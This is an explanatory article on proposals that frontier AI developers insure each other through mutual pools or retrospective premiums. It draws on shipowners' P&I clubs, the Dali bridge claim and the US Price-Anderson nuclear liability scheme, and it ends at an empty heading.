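# Mutual insurance pools and retrospective premiums among AI developers

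## What would it mean for AI developers to insure each other, and why is it proposed?

Mutual insurance among AI developers is a proposal that the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) should pay part of each other's liabilities. Suppose one of them releases an AI agent, a model that acts on computers without step-by-step instructions, and copies of the agent break into hospital and payment systems in several countries. Courts hold the developer liable for $200 billion, but its assets and insurance total $50 billion. Ordinarily, the victims would not receive the other $150 billion. Under mutual insurance, the developer's rivals would pay some or all of it, even though they had no part in the accident.

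The idea has working precedents. Shipowners share large claims through clubs that they jointly own, and US law requires nuclear reactor operators to contribute after a serious accident at any one reactor. Proponents of similar arrangements for AI hope that victims would have more money to draw on, and that developers would monitor each other because they might have to pay for a rival's accident. A government fund could compensate victims without giving developers a reason to monitor each other, so the case for a mutual in particular rests heavily on the monitoring.

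### How insurance divides a loss

A liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else, and liability insurance pays only where such a duty exists, which limits what it can cover for AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that the Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules, but that the law has few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm. Both the developer and the customer who deploys a model shape its behaviour, and courts have yet to settle how responsibility divides between them. A pool of developers would pay nothing for harm if the courts held only the customer liable.

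The premium is the price of cover. The retention is the part of a loss that the insured firm bears before its insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Large firms often cannot find one insurer willing to cover them in full, so they buy policies in layers. For example, a firm might have a retention of $10 million, a first insurer that pays the next $90 million and a second insurer that pays the $400 million above that. If the firm causes a loss of $300 million, it pays $10 million, the first insurer pays $90 million and the second pays $200 million. The second insurer may have bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against any loss that costs it more than $150 million. The reinsurer would then pay $50 million of the $200 million. The top layer ends at $500 million, so 99.75% of a $200 billion loss would be above it.

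Insurers differ in whose money backs the cover. An ordinary commercial insurer usually belongs to outside investors, who profit when premiums exceed claims and lose capital when claims exceed premiums. A policyholder who has paid the premium normally owes nothing more, whatever happens to the other policyholders.

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures its own parent, which pays it premiums to fund future claims. No risk leaves the corporate group unless the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive holds $300 million and a claim comes to $1 billion, the parent is $700 million short, much as it would be if it had saved the $300 million itself. By October 2025, OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek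 summary of Financial Times reporting.

The policyholders of a mutual insurer own it and share its losses and surpluses. The mutual bills them through calls, which may come in advance, based on an estimate of the year's claims, or later, if claims exceed the estimate. Several firms can also jointly own a captive insurer, called a group captive, which works in much the same way.

Under a scheme of retrospective premiums, each participant promises to pay only if a loss occurs, usually up to a cap fixed beforehand, so the scheme need not tie up any capital in advance. However, the promise is worth only what participants can pay when the loss occurs, and AI developers may all be short of money at the same time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback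 from runaway AI* reports that the company told investors in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring regulation that would hurt Anthropic, even if its own models had caused no harm. Rivals therefore already share some of each other's risk without a contract, and they would owe retrospective premiums just as that shared damage was reducing their revenues.

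It also matters at what point the other members start to pay. Here, the responsible firm is the member whose conduct or system caused the loss, and the residual loss is what remains after that firm and its own insurers have paid. If rivals pay only the residual loss, the responsible firm is ruined before they contribute. If the pool instead pays everything above a small retention (the part the firm bears itself), the responsible firm may survive a disaster with little loss, so it has less reason to take care. Insurers call this moral hazard. A separate problem is adverse selection. When every member pays the same price, cover is the best bargain for the riskiest firms, so they are the keenest to join.

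### The judgment-proof problem

The developer in the opening case is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it is liable for. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they have put into the company. Once the damage passes $50 billion, their investment is gone and other people bear the rest, so the shareholders have no financial reason to prevent the remaining $150 billion in damage.

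If a firm with assets *A* has a yearly chance *p* of an accident that causes damage *L*, the expected damage is *p* × *L*, but the expected cost to its shareholders is *p* multiplied by the smaller of *L* and *A*. With a 1% chance, damage of $200 billion and assets of $50 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion a year, of which the shareholders bear $500 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $1 billion a year to everyone together, but only $250 million to the shareholders. If it cost $600 million a year, the shareholders would lose money by adopting it.

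That firm still has some reason to prevent accidents, but it behaves as if the accident were a quarter of its true size. Its incentive to make an accident smaller is weaker. If a system for quickly shutting down runaway agents limited the damage to $50 billion without preventing the accident, it would save the public $150 billion and the shareholders nothing. On these figures, the shareholders would not pay for it.

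The same arithmetic weakens the demand for insurance. A fair premium for covering the last $150 billion would be $1.5 billion a year before the insurer's expenses, but limited liability already gives shareholders that protection for free.

This calculation considers only money, but managers may also care about the victims or fear prison. Actual frontier developers can also be much larger than the invented one. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised $107.3 billion through its share offering and an accompanying private placement. A company in that position might pay a $200 billion judgment and survive.

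Anthropic might still be unable to pay a large judgment. Its market value is a forecast of profits, and it would fall as the judgment approached. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers and landlords could compete with the victims for the same assets. A richer developer has a higher *A*, so it becomes judgment-proof at a higher level of damages, but the same reasoning applies above that level.

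A mutual that pays only the residual loss does not by itself give the responsible firm a stronger incentive to take precautions, because the shareholders in the example can lose at most $50 billion with or without the pool. But it does shift the residual loss, up to the caps, to companies that understand the technology. Supporters argue that these companies would use inspections, prices and the threat of expulsion to secure precautions that the responsible firm's shareholders would not have paid for. This argument fails if members cannot see one another's risks or have no power to act on them.

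### The shortage of cover

The more familiar remedy is to make a risky firm buy insurance from an outside insurer, as most countries require of drivers, but this requires an insurer willing to sell the cover. Jean Eaglesham reported in the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million (the article also ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). That maximum would pay one four-thousandth of the loss in the example. Insurers who specialise in AI told her that the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that those developers would willingly buy billions in cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The policy limits are firmer evidence than these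 statements, because people who sell AI insurance have an interest in describing a large unmet need, and their estimates of liability are not court awards.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of Aon, an insurance broker. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeated that figure as roughly what OpenAI had secured, while Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that accounts of the amount conflicted. Even $300 million is small compared with claims that have already arisen. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle a copyright case, and paid part of it from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped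 indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Anthropic warned in that prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company also called the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent", said that it might fail to get cover on reasonable terms or at all, and acknowledged that its existing policies might not meet all its potential liabilities. Companies going public list risks generously, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so these warnings don't measure how much cover is available, but they are consistent with the policy limits.

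More experience will only partly remove insurers' reasons for holding back. Insurers rely on losses being independent. A thousand houses rarely burn in the same week, so premiums from all the owners can cover the few fires that occur. But a fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. According to the newsletter essay *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but saw the danger in "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the think tank RAND, draws on incident records, lawsuits and insurance filings to identify five mechanisms by which AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of policy.

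Meanwhile, insurers have been moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude, and general liability policies mostly protect the many businesses that use AI rather than the few that develop it. The exclusions may still affect developers indirectly, since a business that has lost its own cover has more reason to seek compensation from the company that made the model.

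A mutual would add the developers' own balance sheets as a source of money to cover these losses, and it might judge the risk with better information than an outside insurer has. It would not make the losses independent, since its few members build similar systems. Some in the industry want the US government to back the largest liabilities instead.

### No such pool exists yet

As of late November 2026, no mutual insurer or scheme of retrospective premiums appears to exist among frontier AI developers. In September, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, urged these developers to form a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pool safety research. Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he knows the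 market and has a commercial stake in it.

It is unclear whether sharing losses would lead AI developers to monitor each other, and some are already considering mutual inspection without shared insurance. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, but had not completed it (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). If fear of a common disaster is enough to produce such testing, a mutual is justified only if it adds something more, such as access to unreleased models or penalties for members that ignore the testers' findings. Sharing losses could also make each company less careful, because the others would help to pay.

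A mutual of frontier AI developers might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The companies already disagree about whether much looser cooperation needs an exemption. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI said they didn't need one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A mutual would go further than the common standards and safety talks in those disputes, because its members would also have to set a price for a competitor's risk and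 decide when to refuse it cover.

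## How do shipowners' clubs share large claims?

Shipowners have been pricing each other's risks, and sometimes refusing them, for more than 170 years. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar clubs for AI, traces the growth of British shipowners' liability to the Merchant Shipping Act of 1854, which exposed them to claims for injured crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property. Marine insurers did not want this business because one accident could produce an enormous claim and they had few past cases to help them set a price. In 1855 some owners therefore formed the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, now the Britannia club, to pay such claims with money collected from one another. It was the first protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer of shipowners' liabilities to third parties.

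Owners had already seen some mutuals work badly. In their older hull clubs, which covered damage to members' own ships, careful owners ended up subsidising careless ones, according to *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover* by the Norwegian club Gard. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, could offer careful owners a better price, so the best members tended to leave, a problem known as adverse selection. The liability clubs had an easier start because outside insurers were not competing for their best members.

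The twelve clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs together insure more than 85% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group's 13th club*. (Gross tonnage, the clubs' basic unit of size, measures a ship's enclosed volume.) Each club is a separate mutual with its own members and reserves. Their Pooling Agreement determines which large claims they share and how they divide the cost, and they also buy reinsurance together.

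### The layers of a claim

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six construction workers died. The ship's club was Britannia, and the accident has led to the largest single claim in the history of P&I insurance.

A shipowner pays the first part of any claim as a deductible, which depends on the ship's terms of cover and the kind of claim. The owner's club then pays up to $10 million alone, and all twelve clubs share the next $90 million through the pool. Reinsurance that the clubs buy jointly covers amounts above $100 million. For the policy year that began on 20 February 2026, the main reinsurance contract pays the next $2.25 billion, and a separate overspill contract pays $1 billion above that (UK P&I Club, 2025). Together with the clubs' own $100 million, these contracts provide up to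 $3.35 billion for one claim. If a claim is larger still, the clubs can bill shipowners through an overspill call.

The Dali claim falls under the terms for 2024/25, when the main contract's upper limit was $250 million lower, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs. The table applies those terms to a claim of $2.8 billion. Rosanes reported in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that by September 2026 insurers' reserves for the Dali, meaning their estimates of what the claim will eventually cost, were slightly higher than that.

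| Who pays | Part of a claim, 2026/27 | Part of a claim, 2024/25 | Share of a $2.8 billion claim in 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship's own club | First $10 million | First $10 million | $10 million |
| All twelve clubs | $10 million to $100 million | $10 million to $100 million | $90 million |
| Main reinsurance contract | $100 million to $2.35 billion | $100 million to $2.1 billion | $2 billion |
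| Overspill reinsurance | $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion | $700 million |
| Shipowners, through overspill calls | Above $3.35 billion | Above $3.1 billion | Nothing |

The broker Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* gives $2.35 billion as the point where the overspill reinsurance for the Dali starts, but that is the 2026/27 figure. The Group's figure of $2.1 billion is also consistent with Rosanes's report that about $300 million of the overspill reinsurance remains.

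The clubs' own layers account for $100 million of the $2.8 billion, or 3.6%. Their share is somewhat larger in practice because they jointly own Hydra, a captive insurer in Bermuda where each club has a separate account protected from the other clubs' losses. Hydra reinsures part of the pool, and in 2024/25 it also bore the first $107.1 million of the year's losses in part of the main reinsurance contract. Even if Hydra paid that whole sum toward the Dali claim, outside reinsurers would pay about 93% of the claim. The clubs can promise billions of dollars mainly because they can buy outside reinsurance above $100 million, and AI developers cannot currently buy anything comparable.

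The Dali claim became this large because the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, did not obtain the $43.7 million cap on liability that they sought from a US court under an 1851 law. Britannia and the pool could have paid that amount, roughly the value of the damaged ship, without using the reinsurance. Instead, the companies agreed in October 2024 to pay the US government $102 million for clean-up and wreck removal, which alone exceeded the clubs' own layers. They later agreed to pay $350 million to the bridge's insurer, ACE American, which had already paid Maryland the same amount. (The headline of The Maritime Executive's *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali's Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts* reverses who paid whom.) In May 2026 they finalised a $2.25 billion settlement with the state, according to CBS News' *Maryland finalizes $2.25 billion settlement with owners,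 operators of ship*. The three settlements total about $2.7 billion.

The final cost is still uncertain. A federal judge has dismissed most of the remaining civil claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. The companies could also recover some of the $2.25 billion under the settlement's terms, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026), but this possibility does not change the clubs' present reserve. In September, the broker Gallagher still expected the claim to exceed $2.8 billion (*P&I Mid-Year Review 2026*, 2026). Reinsurers had priced their 2026 cover using an estimate that was about $1.3 billion too low, according to Insurance Business' *Baltimore bridge loss balloons to $2.8 billion as it rewrites marine record*.

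Clubs may also have to wait for reinsurers to pay. Rosanes reports that one reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, so the clubs advanced the money until it agreed. They could do this because they hold about $6.8 billion in free reserves, which are funds beyond what they expect to need for claims. A new mutual would have no such reserves and might have to bill its members during a similar dispute.

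### The overspill call

The clubs have never levied an overspill call, and claims from the Dali would have to exceed $3.1 billion before they had any reason to. Even then, they could pay from their free reserves, although Gallagher notes that some clubs could do this more easily than others.

If the clubs did bill shipowners, their rules would limit what each ship owed. Gard's *VI Rules on Overspill Claims and Overspill Calls and related matters* sets the cap at 2.5% of a notional liability limit based on the ship's tonnage. The limit comes from a 1976 convention that lets shipowners limit their liability for property damage, and the clubs use its scale even for ships in countries that do not apply it. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, the scale gives about 12.6 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. If each is worth $1.40, the notional limit is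 $17.6 million, and the owner would owe at most about $440,000 for one overspill claim.

Across the whole membership, these small sums add up to billions. For the 2025/26 policy year, Afroze gives a $10 million club retention, reinsurance up to $3.1 billion and a backstop of about $9 billion. The first two figures match the International Group of P&I Clubs' terms for that year, and the insurance broker Marsh's *An eye on P&I* (2025) gives the last as $8.9 billion. The clubs and their reinsurers covered only the first $3.1 billion. The other $5.8 billion was the most the clubs could, in theory, have collected from shipowners after an accident. Some claims had lower limits, with cover capped at $1 billion for oil pollution and $2 billion for passenger claims.

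MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge* reports that, according to the US Justice Department, the collision cost at least $5 billion. If the Dali's insured liabilities had reached $5 billion, they would have exceeded the 2024/25 reinsurance by $1.9 billion. If the maximum overspill call was then about $5.8 billion, as it was a year later, each ship would have owed about a third of its cap. The owner of the 100,000-ton ship would have paid roughly $145,000.

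Clubs might still fail to collect the full amount of an overspill call. Under Gard's rules, the club owes the money from the call only as it receives it, provided it has made reasonable efforts to collect. Lockton adds that if the club whose member caused the accident collects only 80% of its share, the other clubs need contribute only 80% of theirs. The shipowner who caused the loss then bears the shortfall, and the victims bear whatever that owner cannot pay.

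The rules make it hard for an owner to escape a call by leaving. Owners whose ships were covered on the date of the accident remain liable, and a club can demand a guarantee from an owner who has left and withhold payment on that owner's outstanding claims until it is provided. Clubs have three years from the start of a policy year to give notice of a possible overspill claim, which for the Dali means until February 2027. If notice comes later, owners with ships covered in a later year pay instead, so some could pay for an accident that happened before they joined.

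### Who pays in an ordinary year

A club raises most of its money through advance calls and makes a supplementary call to cover any shortfall. Overspill calls are for extreme losses. The club keeps each policy year open for some time while claims develop, then closes it.

An owner who leaves before then may pay a release call to avoid later supplementary calls for the open years. West P&I, a club based in Luxembourg, has closed 2023/24 without a further call and set its release call for 2024/25 at 7.5% of the estimated total call. An owner whose total call for that year was $1 million would pay $75,000 to leave.

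In 2008, when the financial crisis cut the value of clubs' investments, several clubs made supplementary calls that their members had not budgeted for. An owner that had paid $2 million in advance would owe another $500,000 after a 25% supplementary call, even if none of its ships had been in an accident. The clubs' combined reserves are now at a record high, but the clubs still depend on investments. In 2025/26 they lost about $250 million on insurance and earned about $1.1 billion from investments, according to Gallagher. The Shipowners' Club says that owners who move to a commercial insurer with a fixed premium often give the prospect of supplementary and overspill calls as their reason.

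A member's contribution depends on the size of its fleet and the club's assessment of its risk. *Baltimore's Bridge Collapse and the Making of a P&I Super Loss* (Ramidi, 2026) lists tonnage, age and claims history as the traditional factors. Ramidi argues that they understate the danger from a large ship near a bridge or port, since the ship may have had no serious accident before. Past claims help predict frequent, moderate losses, but the Dali's collision with the Baltimore bridge shows that they may be of little use in predicting a rare disaster.

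Owners also pay a charge for the joint reinsurance that depends on the type of ship. In 2026/27 the rate for container ships is $1.0237 per gross ton, up 15% on the previous year, while the rate for dry cargo ships fell 5% to $0.5751. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons pays $102,370 a year. The UK P&I Club attributes the changes to recent losses that reached Hydra and the reinsurers. Careful owners of container ships pay the increase too, so the charge gives them a financial interest in how others run similar ships but only a weak reward for their own care.

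An owner with a bad record might try to find a cheaper club. The clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) allows members to move but restricts the premium a new club may charge them, normally for one year. This makes it harder for a club to win members by undercutting others. European competition authorities have examined such restrictions.

The clubs face similar incentives when they divide the pool's claims among themselves. For the part of a claim between $10 million and $50 million, each club's share depends on its tonnage, premiums and claims record, according to the American Club. West P&I's *Annual Report & Accounts 2026* puts the club's share at 7.63% and attributes this comparatively low figure to its recent record in the pool. At that share, West would pay about $3 million of the $40 million between those limits.

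For the part of a claim between $50 million and $100 million, the club that brings the claim pays 7.5% of the cost and all the clubs divide the rest in proportion to tonnage. On a claim of $100 million or more, that club therefore pays the first $10 million and $3.75 million of this upper layer, in addition to its share of the pooled amount. This $13.75 million gives the club a reason to control its members' risks, though it is only about 0.5% of a claim the size of the Dali's.

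### Conditions of cover

A club can also refuse to insure a ship. Clubs normally require members to keep each ship in class. This means that a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships, has inspected the ship and certified that it meets them. Owners must report serious damage or defects to the society and make the repairs it requires. Many clubs also send their own surveyors to inspect older ships, ships that owners want the club to insure, and ships with worrying claims.

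If a surveyor finds a dangerous hatch cover or a badly maintained engine, the club can require repairs by a certain date. It can exclude claims arising from the defect in the meantime, or refuse to cover the ship at all. Cover can also end when an owner fails to pay calls or becomes insolvent. Afroze describes further conditions on crew training and compliance with environmental law, and says clubs may charge more when members fall short. Shipowners take part in these decisions. The American Club's board, for example, consists largely of people from shipping companies. Professional managers handle most of the daily work, so owners don't have to inspect competitors' ships themselves.

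The threat to withdraw cover is powerful because many ships need proof of insurance to trade. Three treaties are especially important:

- The 1992 oil pollution convention requires insurance for ships that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as bulk cargo.
- The 2001 convention on pollution from ships' fuel applies to ships above 1,000 gross tons.
- The 2007 wreck removal convention applies to ships of at least 300 gross tons.

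Under each treaty, a government issues the ship a certificate after an insurer confirms the required cover. Participating countries must also check that ships using their ports have this cover, including ships that fly another country's flag. The European Union separately requires liability insurance for ships of at least 300 gross tons that enter its ports, and authorities can expel a ship that lacks it. An owner who loses cover must therefore find another acceptable insurer quickly or lose access to many ports.

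These certificates also help victims when an owner is insolvent. Club rules have traditionally required members to pay a claim before the club reimburses them, so a bankrupt owner might be unable to collect from the club. In 1990 Britain's highest court upheld this "pay to be paid" rule in two cases about insolvent shipowners. The treaties let victims claim directly from the insurer for the liabilities the treaties cover, up to specified limits. A mutual for AI developers would face the same problem if it only reimbursed its members, since a developer without enough money to pay a claim could not pay first.

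A dangerous ship can sometimes still sail after a Group club refuses to insure it. Other insurers cover much of the tonnage outside the Group, and some tankers in the sanctioned oil trade have sailed with dubious insurance papers. Inspections can also miss faults. US investigators traced the Dali's first blackout to a single loose wire, and CBS News reports that they found a thermal scan during maintenance could have detected it. Prosecutors have charged Synergy and a superintendent with failing to report a known hazard and making false statements. If those charges are true, the accident also shows how hard it is for a club to act on risks that a member conceals. Whether the clubs have made shipping safer overall is a separate empirical question.

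### Many ships and mostly separate accidents

The clubs can share large claims partly because they insure so many ships. China P&I Club, which applied in October 2026 to become the Group's thirteenth member, alone covers 2,199. Splitting even a claim of several billion dollars among thousands of contributors need not ruin any of them.

The clubs also see enough large accidents to learn from them. For the 2024 policy year they notified the pool of seventeen claims, according to West P&I, and the pool's losses in 2025/26 came to just over $300 million. These figures vary from year to year, but the clubs can use them to set calls and compare one another's records. The Group's long history also lets reinsurers compare premiums with losses over many years.

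Most importantly, shipping accidents are usually independent. The loose wire that cut the Dali's power did not affect other ships, so nearly all the other owners were still earning money to pay their calls. War is an exception because it can affect many ships at once. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it trapped hundreds of ships in the Gulf. Reinsurers also exclude certain war risks in Russian and Ukrainian waters, and the clubs have bought only $125 million of special cover to fill the gap.

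Cyberattacks could produce correlated losses on a larger scale. Since 2022 reinsurers have limited their total annual payments for malicious cyber losses in the higher layers. In 2026/27 they cover each such claim up to $750 million without an annual limit, but above that they pay at most $1.6 billion for the year. If one attack caused three ships to have accidents costing $1.5 billion each, the parts above $750 million would total $2.25 billion. Reinsurers would pay $1.6 billion of that, and the clubs would have to share the remaining $650 million among themselves.

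## How do retrospective premiums work in US nuclear liability law?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US reactor operators to share the cost of a large accident. After an accident at one reactor, the operator of every large commercial reactor in the country could owe up to about $166 million per reactor, spread over several years. Operators owe these retrospective premiums only if the damage exceeds what the plant's own insurance can cover. Only 95 reactors take part in the scheme, whereas the shipowners' clubs can divide an overspill call among thousands of ships.

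### How operators replaced the government

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for the victims of a nuclear catastrophe and to encourage private companies to build reactors despite the risk of enormous claims. Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover at the time. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) trace how the industry's money replaced the government's. They wrote their report, *The Price-Anderson Act*, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors.

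In a 1975 amendment, Congress created the retrospective premium and required all operators of large reactors to take part. Each dollar of industry cover above $60 million reduced the government's indemnity by a dollar. The premium was at most $5 million per reactor, so each newly licensed reactor moved more of the risk from taxpayers to the industry. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the maximum premiums totaled $400 million, and private insurance of $160 million brought the industry's cover to $560 million. From then on, the government effectively owed no indemnity for large operating reactors, and the limit on liability rose with the industry's cover.

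According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million in 1988 and has since required regular adjustments for inflation. In 2024 it extended the Act's cover to reactors licensed through 2065. Reactors already in the scheme keep their cover as long as they operate.

### The layers of cover

The first layer is ordinary insurance. Each plant must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell at a reasonable price, currently $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies, is the only seller. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. A site with several reactors has only one $500 million limit.

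If damage from an accident exceeds $500 million, operators owe an equal premium for every reactor with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, caps this premium at $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24.714 million due in any year. If claims and approved legal costs exceed the first $500 million and the premiums combined, operators can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

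The 95 reactors in the scheme are the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1 in California, which still participates. Legis1 (2026), relaying a government report, also gives 94 operating reactors for August 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts total cover for one accident at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. The table applies these figures to two invented accidents.

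| Source of money | Maximum | $10 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | $15.01 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | $750 million | Nothing | $750 million |
| Congress, if it approves compensation | No fixed amount | Nothing | Up to $3.74 billion |

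The cover depends on how many reactors remain in the scheme. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996. At today's rates, fifteen more reactors would add about $2.5 billion to the cover.

### Collecting the money

In the $10 billion accident, each reactor's share of the second layer is $100 million. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion. The operator of the damaged reactor would owe $100 million for that reactor, the same as for any other, so the retrospective premium on it would cover only 1% of the damage.

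Under the model policy in eCFR's *Appendix I* (2026), the insurers who administer the scheme would estimate the loss, bill operators and give them at least 60 days to pay. They would review the estimate at least once a year, then bill for more or return any excess. Because of the annual limit, operators would pay $24.7 million per reactor in each of the first four years and the last $1.1 million in the fifth. The maximum premium would take seven years to collect, with six full instalments followed by a final $9.7 million, or $17.6 million with the surcharge.

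Victims might need the money sooner. The first year's instalments would raise about $2.35 billion, or $2.85 billion with the site's insurance. If courts and insurers had approved $6 billion of claims by then, the scheme would be $3.15 billion short. Under the Act, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has authorised it. Later premiums would repay the money with interest. The annual limit therefore protects operators from a sudden bill by relying on government credit, even when the industry eventually pays the whole loss.

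Damages from the $20 billion accident would exceed the industry's cover by $3.74 billion. If a court found that damages might exceed the cover, it would have to approve any payments beyond 15% of the liability limit, or about $2.4 billion. It would also oversee a plan for dividing the money, including a share for people whose illnesses had not yet appeared, because the earliest claimants could otherwise use up the fund.

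Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President would have to send Congress an estimate of the damage above the liability limit, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Act commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, and leaves it free to tax reactor operators to raise the money. But the Act guarantees no particular sum, so compensation above the limit would depend on a new decision by Congress.

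### Proof of payment and default

Each year, operators must give the NRC evidence of a guarantee that covers the maximum premium for every reactor they run. They can use:

- a surety bond, under which another company promises to pay if the operator does not
- a letter of credit or an agreed loan
- government securities in escrow
- certified accounts showing enough cash, or enough cash flow within three months
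- another guarantee that the NRC approves

The accounts option is the weakest of these, since it shows that an operator could pay before an accident but sets no money aside.

In 2004 Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined a related weakness. More and more licensed reactor operators were limited liability companies, which could put their parent corporations' assets out of reach. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reply (2004), the GAO agreed that all the operators probably had enough assets to pay. That finding is more than twenty years old, and the annual instalment was then only $10 million per reactor.

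If an operator misses a payment, the 1977 model policy charges interest at three percentage points above an average utility bond yield. The insurers also cover unpaid premiums, but the model policy limits this to $23.25 million per accident, less than one reactor's annual instalment today. Current policies may have a different limit, though American Nuclear Insurers confirms that it still has this kind of obligation.

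The NRC can then pay the missing premium and recover it from the operator. Its payment creates a lien, a legal claim over all of the operator's property. If the NRC finds that the operator can afford to repay it but the operator does not do so within 120 days, the NRC must take steps to suspend the operator's licence for 30 days. It can later terminate the licence. These penalties are severe for a company earning money from a working reactor, but they would do little to make a bankrupt one pay.

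If an operator defaulted on its premium, the others would not have to make up the difference, because the policy calculates each reactor's share from what all the reactors are supposed to pay. Unlike the shipowners' clubs, the nuclear scheme has government backing when a premium is missing, although the NRC may need Congress to provide the money.

### Why safe and unsafe reactors pay the same

The Act limits each operator to a pro rata share of the loss, and the NRC's rules set the same maximum premium for every large reactor. An operator therefore owes one ninety-fifth of the second-layer loss for each of its large reactors, whatever the reactor's age, location or safety record.

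From 1975 until Congress removed the power in 1988, the NRC could set lower premiums for individual reactors after considering their size, location and other hazards. The NRC can still reduce an annual instalment if it would cause undue hardship to a company with several reactors, or if more than one accident happens in a year. However, the operator must pay the difference later with interest, and the reduction does not depend on how safely it runs the reactor.

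The premium doesn't closely track nuclear capacity either. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one large reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, rather than the $995.6 million it could owe if each reactor counted separately. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer.

An equal premium is easy to calculate, and it does not require the NRC to rank reactors by their chance of causing a disaster that may never have happened before. But it gives careful operators no discount. In a voluntary pool, the safest operators would have a reason to leave, as careful shipowners left the old hull clubs. Reactor operators cannot do this, because the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of any operator without the required cover. A voluntary pool of AI developers could also charge equal premiums, but it would not have this protection against adverse selection.

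### Who is liable, and for how much

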